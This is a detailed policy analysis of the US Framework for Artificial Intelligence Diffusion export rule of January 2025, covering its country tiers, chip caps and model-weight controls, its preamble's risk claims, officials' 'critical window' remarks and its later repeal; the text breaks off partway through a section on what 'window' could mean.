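# The critical-window argument in the January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion

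## What the rule contained and what became of it

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was a United States export regulation that limited where companies could build up large stocks of advanced AI chips and who could hold the most capable AI models. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It soon became known as the diffusion rule, "diffusion" meaning the spread of the technology from country to country. Officials defended it by saying that the United States was in a "critical window", a limited period in which an action can have effects that it could not have later. They wanted to protect a short American lead over China during that period. How long such a window might last depends partly on when developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Forecasts of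 that date differ widely.

The rule never operated in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

### Export controls, and why they came to cover AI

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control exports, and the President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, keeps the list of controlled items, rules on licence applications and investigates violations.

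Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves them, and approval depends largely on the policy by which BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of approval" BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless it finds a reason to grant it.

These controls also apply outside the United States, so BIS could set out to ration chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Polish company buys. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule puts a foreign-made chip under US regulations if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS also controls the re-export of such a chip from one foreign country to another and its transfer between owners inside a country.

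Chips drew the attention of export controllers because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. "Frontier" here describes the most capable AI models at a given time and the largest computing clusters used to train them. Chips are also easier to control than research ideas or data, because they are physical objects that come from few suppliers and can be counted. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to China of AI chips above set performance levels, and of equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023 it redrew those levels to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries. The concern about those countries was diversion, which means passing controlled chips, or access to them, to a user who is not allowed to have them.

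Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the chips or the training, so controls on chips alone can't stop someone from obtaining a model this way. A White House fact sheet of 13 January 2025 listed the harms that officials feared from powerful AI in the wrong hands, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance.

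BIS issued the diffusion rule as an "interim final rule", which an agency makes law before taking comments, rather than first publishing a proposal and collecting comments on it, as US agencies ordinarily do. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a description of the form as one often reserved for "emergencies and other times of need". Its use here is only a weak sign that BIS thought time was short, since the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 were also interim final rules, and the 2018 act lets Commerce skip the usual notice and comment.

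The preamble, the explanatory part of a federal rule that precedes the binding text, is better evidence of what the government thought, because BIS had to give its reasons there in writing. The binding text amends ten parts of the Code of Federal Regulations and specifies exactly how much chip power a country may receive, but it doesn't explain why. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, described the rule as the product of a broad process across government agencies, so the reasons in the preamble carry more weight than one official's remarks to reporters, although such remarks can be franker.

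### The rule in outline

The rule required a licence to send advanced computing chips, or the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Nearly everything else in the rule was either an exception to that requirement or a policy for granting licences under it.

BIS expressed its limits on buyers' computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing any TPP figure in the rule by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture.

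The control on weights was new. It applied to closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A developer would need roughly 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed to reach that number in three months. Anyone could still publish weights freely, and the control did not cover published weights. The binding text, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If open models improved enough, this exemption would raise the threshold above 10^26, so that BIS would not control weights that were no better than those anyone could download.

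The rule divided countries into three groups to determine who could receive chips and weights. These groups are commonly called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but the binding text does not use those names.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners:

- in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland;
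- elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

Companies based in these places could import unlimited numbers of chips for use there. According to Mayer Brown (2025), BIS chose these places because they had measures to prevent diversion and shared security and foreign policy interests with the United States. The list divided existing alliances. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that it included only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union. Poland and Portugal, which are also members of NATO, were in the second group.

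Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule set a presumption of denial for applications to send advanced chips to these places or to companies headquartered in them, wherever those companies operated. The headquarters test also applied to the other tiers, so a data centre in Germany did not get Tier 1 treatment if its parent company was Brazilian.

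Tier 2 was every other country, and most of the rule's provisions concerned it. An ordinary buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Larger orders needed one, and BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for that country reached the country cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. Beyond the cap, its policy was denial. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. BIS reserved a list in the regulations for such countries, which was still empty in late July 2025, according to the codified version in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

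For companies that wanted to build on a larger scale in Tier 2 there was a separate channel, in which BIS would approve the company once and then let it import without individual licences. The binding text called such a company a validated end user, and there were two sorts:

- A Universal Validated End User (UVEU) had to have its headquarters in a Tier 1 country, and could then build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.
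- A National Validated End User (NVEU) could come from any country outside Tier 3, but needed a fresh authorisation for each country in which it wanted to operate. It received an allocation of its own in each, larger than the country cap and growing over time.

Neither sort counted against the host country's cap, according to the questions and answers on BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In return, the companies had to secure their data centres to the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, vet their staff, cut Chinese equipment out of their supply chains and report their chip holdings twice a year. Outside Tier 1, they needed permission from BIS to train a model above the weights threshold, but they could run finished models for customers. This distinction between training a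 model and using it recurs throughout the government's case.

### From announcement to repeal

Officials briefed reporters on the rule in a call on Sunday 12 January 2025. The administration announced it the next day, when it formally took effect, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January at 90 FR 4544. Donald Trump became president on 20 January. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and they had until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding security requirements, which covered data centres, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

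This timetable is a little at odds with a case built on urgency. BIS explained in the opening of the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces, that the requirements were new and the industry needed time to study the rule and comment on it. That is a fair reason for the delay, but it meant that an administration with five days left published a rule only its successor could enforce.

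On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced under the next administration that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Industry and partner governments had already protested against the rule.

The diffusion rule remained law for eighteen months without being enforced, because the announcement of non-enforcement did not repeal it. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a rule for review that would carry out the administration's AI Action Plan, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The regulatory agenda had described this project as a partial rescission of the diffusion rule, with a simpler framework to follow it. In May the GAO concluded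 that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, since it remained legally in effect and the government has five years to pursue a violation.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when BIS published another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It "formally rescinds" the diffusion regulations and states that BIS never enforced them. Because no country ever reached its cap under threat of a penalty, there is no record of how the rule affected China's access to chips or the business of American firms. The critical-window argument can therefore be judged only by testing the rule's premises and forecasts against events.

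Commerce has removed the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights. An investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), also lists the data-centre programme for validated users and the register of Tier 1 countries among the deletions. Gayed overstates the change slightly by presenting it as the repeal of the entire rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing and storage survives, as does the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

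BIS replaced the rest with narrower controls aimed at remote access to chips, which the earlier controls had not stopped. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in a third country, because BIS had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also need one for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Gibson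 Dunn predicted in January 2025 that the concerns behind the diffusion rule would continue to influence the Trump administration. That was right as far as Chinese access to American compute goes, but no later rule has tried to set a ceiling for most of the world's countries. The November rule is in force as of December 2026, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

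## What the preamble says about advanced AI and about time

The preamble to the diffusion rule fills about thirteen pages of the Federal Register, and it is where one would expect to read about a decisive moment in AI if the government believed one was near. It is alarming in places but contains few dates. BIS named particular harms that better models would make easier and expected the next generation of models to bring those harms closer, but it did not forecast AGI.

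### The opening case: risks and benefits

The argument about AI itself takes up about a page, under the heading "Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI Models". BIS wrote that over the previous decade models had improved strikingly at reasoning, coding, and recognising and producing images and voices. These improvements could "increasingly support AI agents", systems that act on software or physical equipment as well as answering questions. BIS also wrote that laypeople could now write code or use scientific tools that had once required specialised skills. It presented this as a useful application, but a paragraph later it treated the same effect as a danger, since a layperson who can use a laboratory's tools can also misuse them.

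In the only sentence in this part that predicts technical progress, BIS wrote that improvements "may continue" as developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models. Someone sure that AGI was a few years away would be unlikely to write so cautiously. BIS did not explain its caution, but in the months before the rule, people in the industry were arguing about whether larger training runs still brought the gains they used to. In TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that such doubts had come up at every stage and that scaling would "probably" continue.

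According to the preamble's central finding, experts from across the government had determined that better models "will enable malicious actors" to do things that gravely threaten American security and foreign policy aims. This claim is conditional, because the preceding sentence says only that models "may" keep improving. If they do, people with bad intentions will be able to use them to do serious harm. BIS did not name the experts, give a probability or specify how much models would have to improve.

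BIS took its list of harms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. On this list, AI models have the potential to:

- enable advanced military and intelligence applications;
- make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- support powerful offensive cyber operations;
- assist in human rights violations, for example through mass surveillance.

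Only the weapons example gets much detail. BIS wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let non-experts design and produce chemical or biological weapons at low cost. The language weakens as the argument gets more specific, from "will enable" in the experts' finding to "have the potential to" in the list and "could" in the example. This may be justified, because a general claim can be more certain than any one of its examples when only one of them has to come true. The experts may also have relied on classified evidence, but a reader of the preamble has to take the stronger claim on trust.

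### The two reports behind the list

BIS cited two government reports from 2024 for these harms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) is dated 5 February 2024 and covers threats "primarily during the next year", a period that was nearly over when BIS published the rule. The assessment is reasonable evidence that the intelligence agencies already worried about AI, but weak evidence about the models of 2026 or 2027.

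BIS left out a passage of the assessment that has more to do with timing than anything BIS used. According to *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024), the intelligence agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading so fast that companies and governments found it hard to shape norms for them. The warning would have suited a rule about diffusion because it concerned how fast AI was spreading.

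The Department of Homeland Security produced the other report, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It stemmed from President Biden's executive order on AI and reached the White House in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). It became public only in June. BIS cited it for the finding that advances in AI "may lower the barriers to entry" for states and others who want weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not exaggerate the report, because the department had been just as careful. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's statement that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland".

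The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The office used "may" in the report, but Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in an interview for GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". So the cautious wording of an official document doesn't show that the officials behind it were equally unsure.

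All four harms on the list involve people using AI to hurt others. The preamble does not discuss an AI system that escapes human control or pursues its own aims. BIS came closest when it quoted, without elaborating, President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections.

### The benefits

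BIS discussed the benefits of AI at about the same length as the risks. It wrote that AI could improve access to healthcare, education and food and help to combat climate change. Its examples were more productive pharmaceutical companies, better climate models and personalised tutors. BIS connected these benefits to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The only future year in this part of the preamble is therefore a development policy date, unrelated to when AI might reach any particular level.

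BIS attached a condition to the benefits, which it expected from models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". This condition matters to the argument because if the same models can produce both the harms and the benefits, a government has a reason to control who holds them, but also a reason not to ban their export. A licensing system with exceptions for approved companies and countries follows fairly naturally. BIS also said that foreign users might discover beneficial applications that American firms would miss, which also supports such a system.

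BIS did not estimate the likelihood of any harm or the value of any benefit, and the only burden it quantified was paperwork, at about 800 additional submissions. In its summary, it also stated the threats slightly more firmly than the benefits. It wrote that advanced models "pose unique threats" but only "have the potential to" bring unique benefits, even though it described most of the threats as potential too.

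The preamble's broadest statement about AI is a quotation from President Biden's speech to the United Nations in September 2024. Biden said that AI would transform "our ways of life, our ways of work, and our ways of war". The quotation does not include a date for these changes.

### Present models, the next generation and later ones

BIS treated all future models alike in the opening part of the preamble, but was more specific about which models it meant when it later explained the controls. The table lists its main statements.

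| Models | What BIS wrote | How firmly | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Models below 10^26 training operations "have shown concerning capabilities" | As a fact, without examples | January 2025 |
| Next generation | Models trained on 10^26 operations "will significantly reduce the barriers" to threatening activities | Without a hedge; government experts "agree" | None, but a level of compute |
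| Later | Performance improvements "may continue" | With a hedge | None |
| Later | More capable models "will enable malicious actors" to do serious harm | Without a hedge, but only if models keep improving | None |
| Later | Developers plan far larger clusters and training runs | As a fact about their plans | "By the end of this decade" |
| Later | Increasingly powerful models will "continue to be available from foreign sources" | As BIS's "expectation" | None |

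The boldest of these statements concerns the next generation of models. It is also the easiest to overlook, because BIS placed it ten pages in, among the reasons for controlling model weights. BIS was explaining why it would presumptively deny licences for the weights of the most advanced models. It wrote that controlling models below the threshold would achieve nothing, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, but that models at the threshold had not yet spread and would make threatening activities significantly easier.

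BIS gave no date for these models, but they can't have been far off. Elsewhere in the preamble, when explaining how far some foreign clusters should trail the frontier, it equated one generation with about 12 months. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025) also suggests the models were close. It reported that the frontier models of the day were trained on clusters of around 20,000 H100s, and that the next generation was already training on around 100,000. At 40 percent of its top speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^26 operations in about a month. BIS was therefore in effect predicting a significant increase in danger within a year or so, although this is an inference from its definition of the next generation and BIS did not draw it.

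The prediction also depends on whether training compute is a good measure of what a model can do. BIS called it "a reasonable proxy" and cited a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But architectures and training methods change, as BIS recognized. It wrote that unpublished algorithmic advances were one reason the best closed-weight models outperformed the best open ones, and it promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

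Later research suggests how quickly the proxy goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls roughly sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and under 3 × 10^24 after two years, both well below the threshold.

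Efficiency gains make BIS's warning about dangerous capabilities more plausible, since such capabilities would arrive sooner and cost less. But they also mean that a control set at 10^26 operations would soon miss models with those capabilities. The rule's only automatic adjustment, which followed the best published model, could raise the threshold but never lower it.

The preamble's one dated statement about later models describes what companies intended to build. BIS wrote that leading developers had increased the compute and data behind their largest models "by many orders of magnitude over the last decade" and were still increasing them by several multiples each year. It said they planned to have clusters many times larger than any that existed by the end of the decade, to train models with many times more operations. Combined with the claim that compute predicts performance, this implies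 much more capable models by 2030, but BIS did not describe what such models could do.

### A delay for each generation

The preamble comes closest to a critical-window argument when it discusses how model weights spread. BIS wrote that a terrorist organisation, or anyone else who obtained the weights of an advanced model, could gain "permanent access" to everything the model can do. Because weights are easy to copy, even a single diversion would be hard to contain. A government can therefore control who has a model only in the period after a developer has trained it and before its weights have leaked.

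That period begins again with every new model. BIS wanted "staged, responsible diffusion", in which the most advanced weights and largest clusters would spread globally only after people better understood the risks of each generation and had time to develop safety measures. BIS also expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad, so it concluded that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. It sought to delay the spread of each generation and did not claim that it could keep any given capability from the rest of the world permanently.

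The argument for repeated delay is easier to defend than the argument for a single window, because it does not depend on guessing when the decisive moment will come. It also gives less reason for urgency, because a government that fails to slow the spread of one generation can still act on the next, unless one generation matters far more than the others. A critical-window argument needs a reason to think that one generation does. BIS came close to giving such a reason when it singled out models trained on 10^26 operations, but it did not claim that the first such models would settle anything permanently.

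### The words BIS used for time

The preamble's vocabulary fits this reading. BIS did not use the terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "window" in it. The closest it came to the first two was "general purpose models", which it used for the models behind the frontier that it thought not worth controlling.

"Frontier" appears seven times. BIS defined it as "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time" and called it "constantly advancing". By that definition there is always a frontier, however capable the best models are, so a rule about the frontier does not by itself imply a forecast and would apply just as well if progress slowed.

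"Next generation" appears once, in the sentence about 10^26 operations. The plural "years" appears six times, always in connection with chip allocations. BIS projected how fast clusters would probably grow "over the next three years" and set allocations for 2025 to 2027. It declined to set any for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing, and it promised to review the matter annually. Nothing in the preamble suggests that BIS expected AI to reach a turning point in 2027.

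The preamble also gives no estimate of how far the United States was ahead of China. BIS wrote about American "leadership" in AI, which it treated as a security interest that Congress had written into the Export Control Reform Act. It made clear that China should not get the best chips, and mentioned China mainly as the target of earlier controls and as the home of companies that had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

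Early commentary used similarly open-ended language. On the day of the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) that the rule sought to set terms for a market that would produce the world's most powerful technological systems "in the coming years". The talk of a critical window came from officials who presented the rule to the public.

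### What changed between the draft and the final text

A draft of the rule dated 10 December 2024, which leaked shortly before publication, shows that BIS did not tone down its most important claim about AI in the last weeks. In the draft, as quoted by Transformer, technical experts from across the government agreed that the next generation of models, trained on 10^26 operations, would significantly reduce the barriers to threatening activities. The sentence appears essentially word for word on page 4554 of the final Federal Register text. BIS had also posted a copy of the rule on its website before publication, with a note that the Federal Register text would prevail if the two differed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

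BIS kept it while revising other parts of the draft. The
agency changed the country caps and lowered from 10 percent to 7 the share of its computing power that a universal validated user could place in any one country outside Tier 1. It also rewrote the statement of the rule's aim. In the draft, "only a select group of foreign entities and destinations" would have access to the most advanced American weights or to the clusters needed to train them. In the final text, companies could store those weights abroad only "under stringent security conditions" and would build the large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

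The new wording is more tactful towards countries outside the select group and presents their exclusion as a matter of risk. It leaves the claims about AI unchanged. If anyone inside the government objected that the prediction about the next generation was too strong, they did not get it changed.

### Possible reasons for naming harms instead of AGI

In the preamble, BIS wrote about weapons, cyber operations and surveillance but did not mention AGI. The text does not show why, and the several plausible explanations have different implications for what officials believed.

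The law probably partly explains why the preamble names specific harms rather than AGI. The preamble quotes the 2018 act, which directs BIS to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" at the expense of American security. Under the act, controls should also focus on core technologies capable of posing a serious threat. A model that helps people make biological weapons easily fits that language. BIS could also have written about AGI under the act, since a machine that could do most intellectual work would plainly have military uses, but it would have had to define such a machine and defend a forecast of when it would arrive. For the named harms, BIS could cite findings that other departments had already published.

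BIS also had a precedent in its first chip controls, imposed in October 2022. It justified those by the use of AI in military planning, autonomous weapons systems and mass surveillance, and by the use of advanced computing in designing weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 list extends that one, mainly by adding the risk that a model could help a non-expert do what once took a state or a trained scientist. Repeating familiar categories let BIS describe the new controls as "a logical extension" of the old ones.

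A threshold based on training operations would also have been more practical than one based on AGI. An exporter can count the operations used to train a model, and BIS can check the count, but neither can easily establish whether a model is AGI because there is no agreed test for it.

Or the officials who worked on the text may have disagreed about AGI, or thought it too distant to matter. Commerce consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and a document that so many offices have to accept tends to keep the claims that none of them disputes. The preamble neither directly supports this explanation nor rules it out, so the absence of AGI from the text is poor evidence of what officials privately expected. It does mean that the written case for the rule doesn't depend on an AGI forecast. Someone who expects no AGI for decades could still accept that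 case if they believe that models only slightly more advanced than those of January 2025 would make serious attacks easier.

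## What officials meant by a critical window

Officials made a bolder case for the rule in public than BIS did in the preamble. On a call on Sunday 12 January 2025, the day before the announcement, they told reporters that AI might soon surpass people in whole fields of science and that the United States was only months ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, spoke on the call. News reports attribute the phrase "critical window" to an unnamed senior official.

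### The press call of 12 January

"We're in a critical window right now, particularly vis-à-vis China," the senior White House official said, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025). The official said that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. "And so every minute counts from our perspective," the official added.

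The estimate of six to 18 months is loose, and the official did not say who had made it. It also covered only models, so it does not directly measure the American lead in chips or data centres. BIS treated about 12 months as one generation of models, so the range runs from half a generation to one and a half. Chinese developers would match a new American model well before its successor appeared if the lead were six months, but only after the successor came out if it were 18.

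Sullivan said on the record that many leading AI developers were projecting that AI would surpass human ability in fields "from physics to biology to electrical engineering", and would do so "in the very near future". He said this would have economic and technological implications, and "fairly profound" ones for national security. Stoddart (2025), in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, quotes him most fully.

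Given this forecast, he said, the government had two duties. The first was to preserve, protect and extend American leadership in AI, particularly over strategic competitors. The second, as Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* reported, was to spread the benefits of American AI abroad, partly through new data centres around the world to run AI applications.

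Sullivan attributed the forecast to the developers without saying that the government shared it, and he gave no number of years. Developers are well placed to make such a forecast because they see their own models before anyone else does, but they also use it to raise money. The forecast still goes well beyond the preamble, in which BIS wrote only that improvements "may continue". It is a little narrower than a forecast of AGI, since a system could outperform physicists at physics and still fail at much other intellectual work.

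Sullivan also said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States or in the territory of its closest allies, so that the capacity would not be "off-shored, like chips and batteries". That fear did much to shape the rule's three tiers. The Washington Times (2025) includes a remark that the rule would make it hard for strategic competitors to evade the controls through smuggling and remote access, which were China's existing routes to American computing power.

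Raimondo talked mostly about the present. Defense One quotes her as saying that the United States "leads the world in AI now" and that it was critical to keep it that way. She said adversaries could use AI to run nuclear simulations, develop biological weapons and advance their militaries. According to Stoddart, she told reporters that "the focus is on the frontier", by which she meant the most advanced models and the largest clusters, and she wanted ordinary commercial AI business to continue uninterrupted. She did not estimate the length of the lead in these remarks or predict when AI would reach any particular level.

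A senior White House official also used speed as an argument for loosening controls. The official said many countries had waited a very long time for licences, whether for 64 chips or 2,000, and the rule would remove the licence requirement for small orders.

### Who spoke of a window

According to Fox Business, Sullivan pointed to a "critical time window" in the competition with China when reporters asked whether officials had consulted the incoming Trump administration. He then said that the United States was only six to 18 months ahead.

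The phrase is nearly the same in both reports and the estimate is identical, so they probably describe a single remark. The terms of the call may explain why Defense One withheld the speaker's name. Officials on such calls often make opening statements under their own names and then take questions on condition that reporters identify them only by rank, and Fox Business places the remark in an answer to a question. Both the unnamed official and Sullivan, in his named statement, used the phrase "from our perspective", but this is weak evidence that they were the same person because the expression is common. The safest description of the speaker is a senior White House official who was probably Sullivan.

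If it was Sullivan, the same man relayed the forecast of superhuman science and gave the figure for the lead, so it is fair to treat the two remarks as parts of one argument. If it was someone else, readers partly created the argument by combining the remarks.

The question that prompted the remark matters more than the speaker's name. By asking whether the outgoing government had consulted its successor, the reporter was in effect asking why it had not left the decision to that successor. "We're in a critical window" was an explanation of why officials were publishing the rule with a week left in office. It was not necessarily a considered theory about the history of AI as well, though it could have been, and officials may well have believed that the competition with China was too close to allow a delay of several months while a new team settled in.

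The Associated Press report *White House holds news briefing as Biden administration proposes new rules* (Boak and O'Brien, 2025) supports that reading. It says officials felt they had to act quickly, hoping to preserve a perceived advantage of six to 18 months. Unlike the other accounts, it adds that this lead could easily erode if competitors stockpiled chips and used them to make further gains.

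### Statements of 13 January and after

The documents the government issued the next day contain neither the figure for the lead nor the forecast about the sciences. The strongest statement about progress in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), comes from Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary who ran the bureau. He said that AI had advanced rapidly for a decade and "will only grow more powerful", producing highly capable models with significant military as well as civilian uses. This is firmer than the preamble's "may continue" but gives no date. In his statement in the release, Sullivan discussed American leadership and the location of frontier training but did not mention months or a window.

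The White House fact sheet comes closest to urgency in its opening lines, which describe AI as "quickly becoming central to both security and economic strength" and call on the United States to "act decisively to lead this transition". It also says that the country must not offshore the technology and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". It contains no forecast either. Officials may have left out a figure because people might ask for its source, or because the agencies did not agree on one. The government's two most time-bound claims come from a telephone call.

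President Biden addressed the subject that afternoon in a foreign policy speech at the State Department. "We are in the lead, and must stay in the lead," he said of AI, as quoted by Grant in *Biden's Parting Shot on AI*. He said the country must not offshore AI as it had offshored computer chips. He also said AI had the power to reshape economies, governments, national security and "entire societies", but did not say when this would happen. According to WAMC's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025), he called on his successor to continue his work in two areas, AI and climate.

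Sullivan spoke to the press again on 13 January, this time on camera. A reporter asked him about the timing of the AI rule and the new sanctions on Russian oil, both of which had come in the administration's last days. He defended the timing of the two measures quite differently, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025).

He said that oil prices had been so high in 2022 that sanctions would have hurt American consumers badly. The market was now well supplied, which created an opportunity that had not existed a year earlier. This argument describes a window in the ordinary sense because it identifies the change that created the opportunity.

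Sullivan said officials had been working on the AI rule "for going on a year now" because it was hard to keep the frontier in the United States and allied countries while giving everyone else the hardware to use AI. The work took many meetings of senior officials and conversations with the president, he said, and it "ultimately came together towards the end". Officials had told the incoming team about the rule but had not coordinated it with them. "The key for us was making sure that we had it in place," Sullivan said. He did not cite the six to 18 months, although it would have been an obvious answer.

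Sullivan used more dramatic language later in the same briefing, when a reporter asked what he considered the greatest geopolitical threat. He replied that the most consequential thing happening in the world was the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform it. He said the United States had to stay ahead and shape the rules, and that the stakes would be profound if China determined the future of AI instead.

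Sullivan (2024) had already used the word "breathtaking" in an October speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, to describe a technology changing so fast that a given application might look fundamentally different six weeks later. He had also stressed the "huge uncertainty" about how AI would grow. Reporters' accounts of the January call quote the developers' projections without any such caution. A government can have good reason to act on an uncertain forecast when the stakes are high, and that argument would have been easier to defend than the claim that the event is close.

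Sullivan's last reported remarks on timing while in office came in an Axios interview published on 18 January. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed in the race. He was calmer in the direct quotations, saying that he was not "an AI doomer" and that the country could seize the opportunities of AI if it managed the risks. The dangers he listed included the spread of "extremely powerful and lethal weapons", the loss of jobs and a flood of misinformation.

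Axios also summarized what Biden's senior officials had said in private: they had other worries about AI, but every conversation came back to China, and they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. This is a reporter's paraphrase of unnamed officials, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the race with China mattered more to them than one would guess from the preamble.

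### Four things "window" could mean

A window of opportunity closes when something happens, and officials never said plainly what that would be. Their remarks fit four different answers.

The official on the call meant that the American lead over China could run out, and both the figure of six to 18 months and the phrase "every minute counts" referred to that lead. But the length of a lead doesn't show how long it will last. If American models are 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed, they will still be 12 months ahead in five years. The lead creates urgency only if it is already shrinking or will shrink unless officials act now. Only the Associated Press account of the call suggests either, and it reports a conditional fear that the lead "could" erode if competitors stockpiled chips.

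The critical window may have meant the period in which very powerful AI could arrive. Sullivan's "very near future" supports this meaning, as do his remarks about breathtaking speed and the "next few years" in Axios. It would also explain why a short lead mattered so much. A country gains little from a six-month lead in an ordinary year, but it might gain a great deal if, during those six months, only its developers had a system that outperformed human scientists. Sullivan came close to making this connection when he moved from the developers' forecast to the duty to protect American leadership, but no report shows that he or anyone else on the call stated it explicitly.

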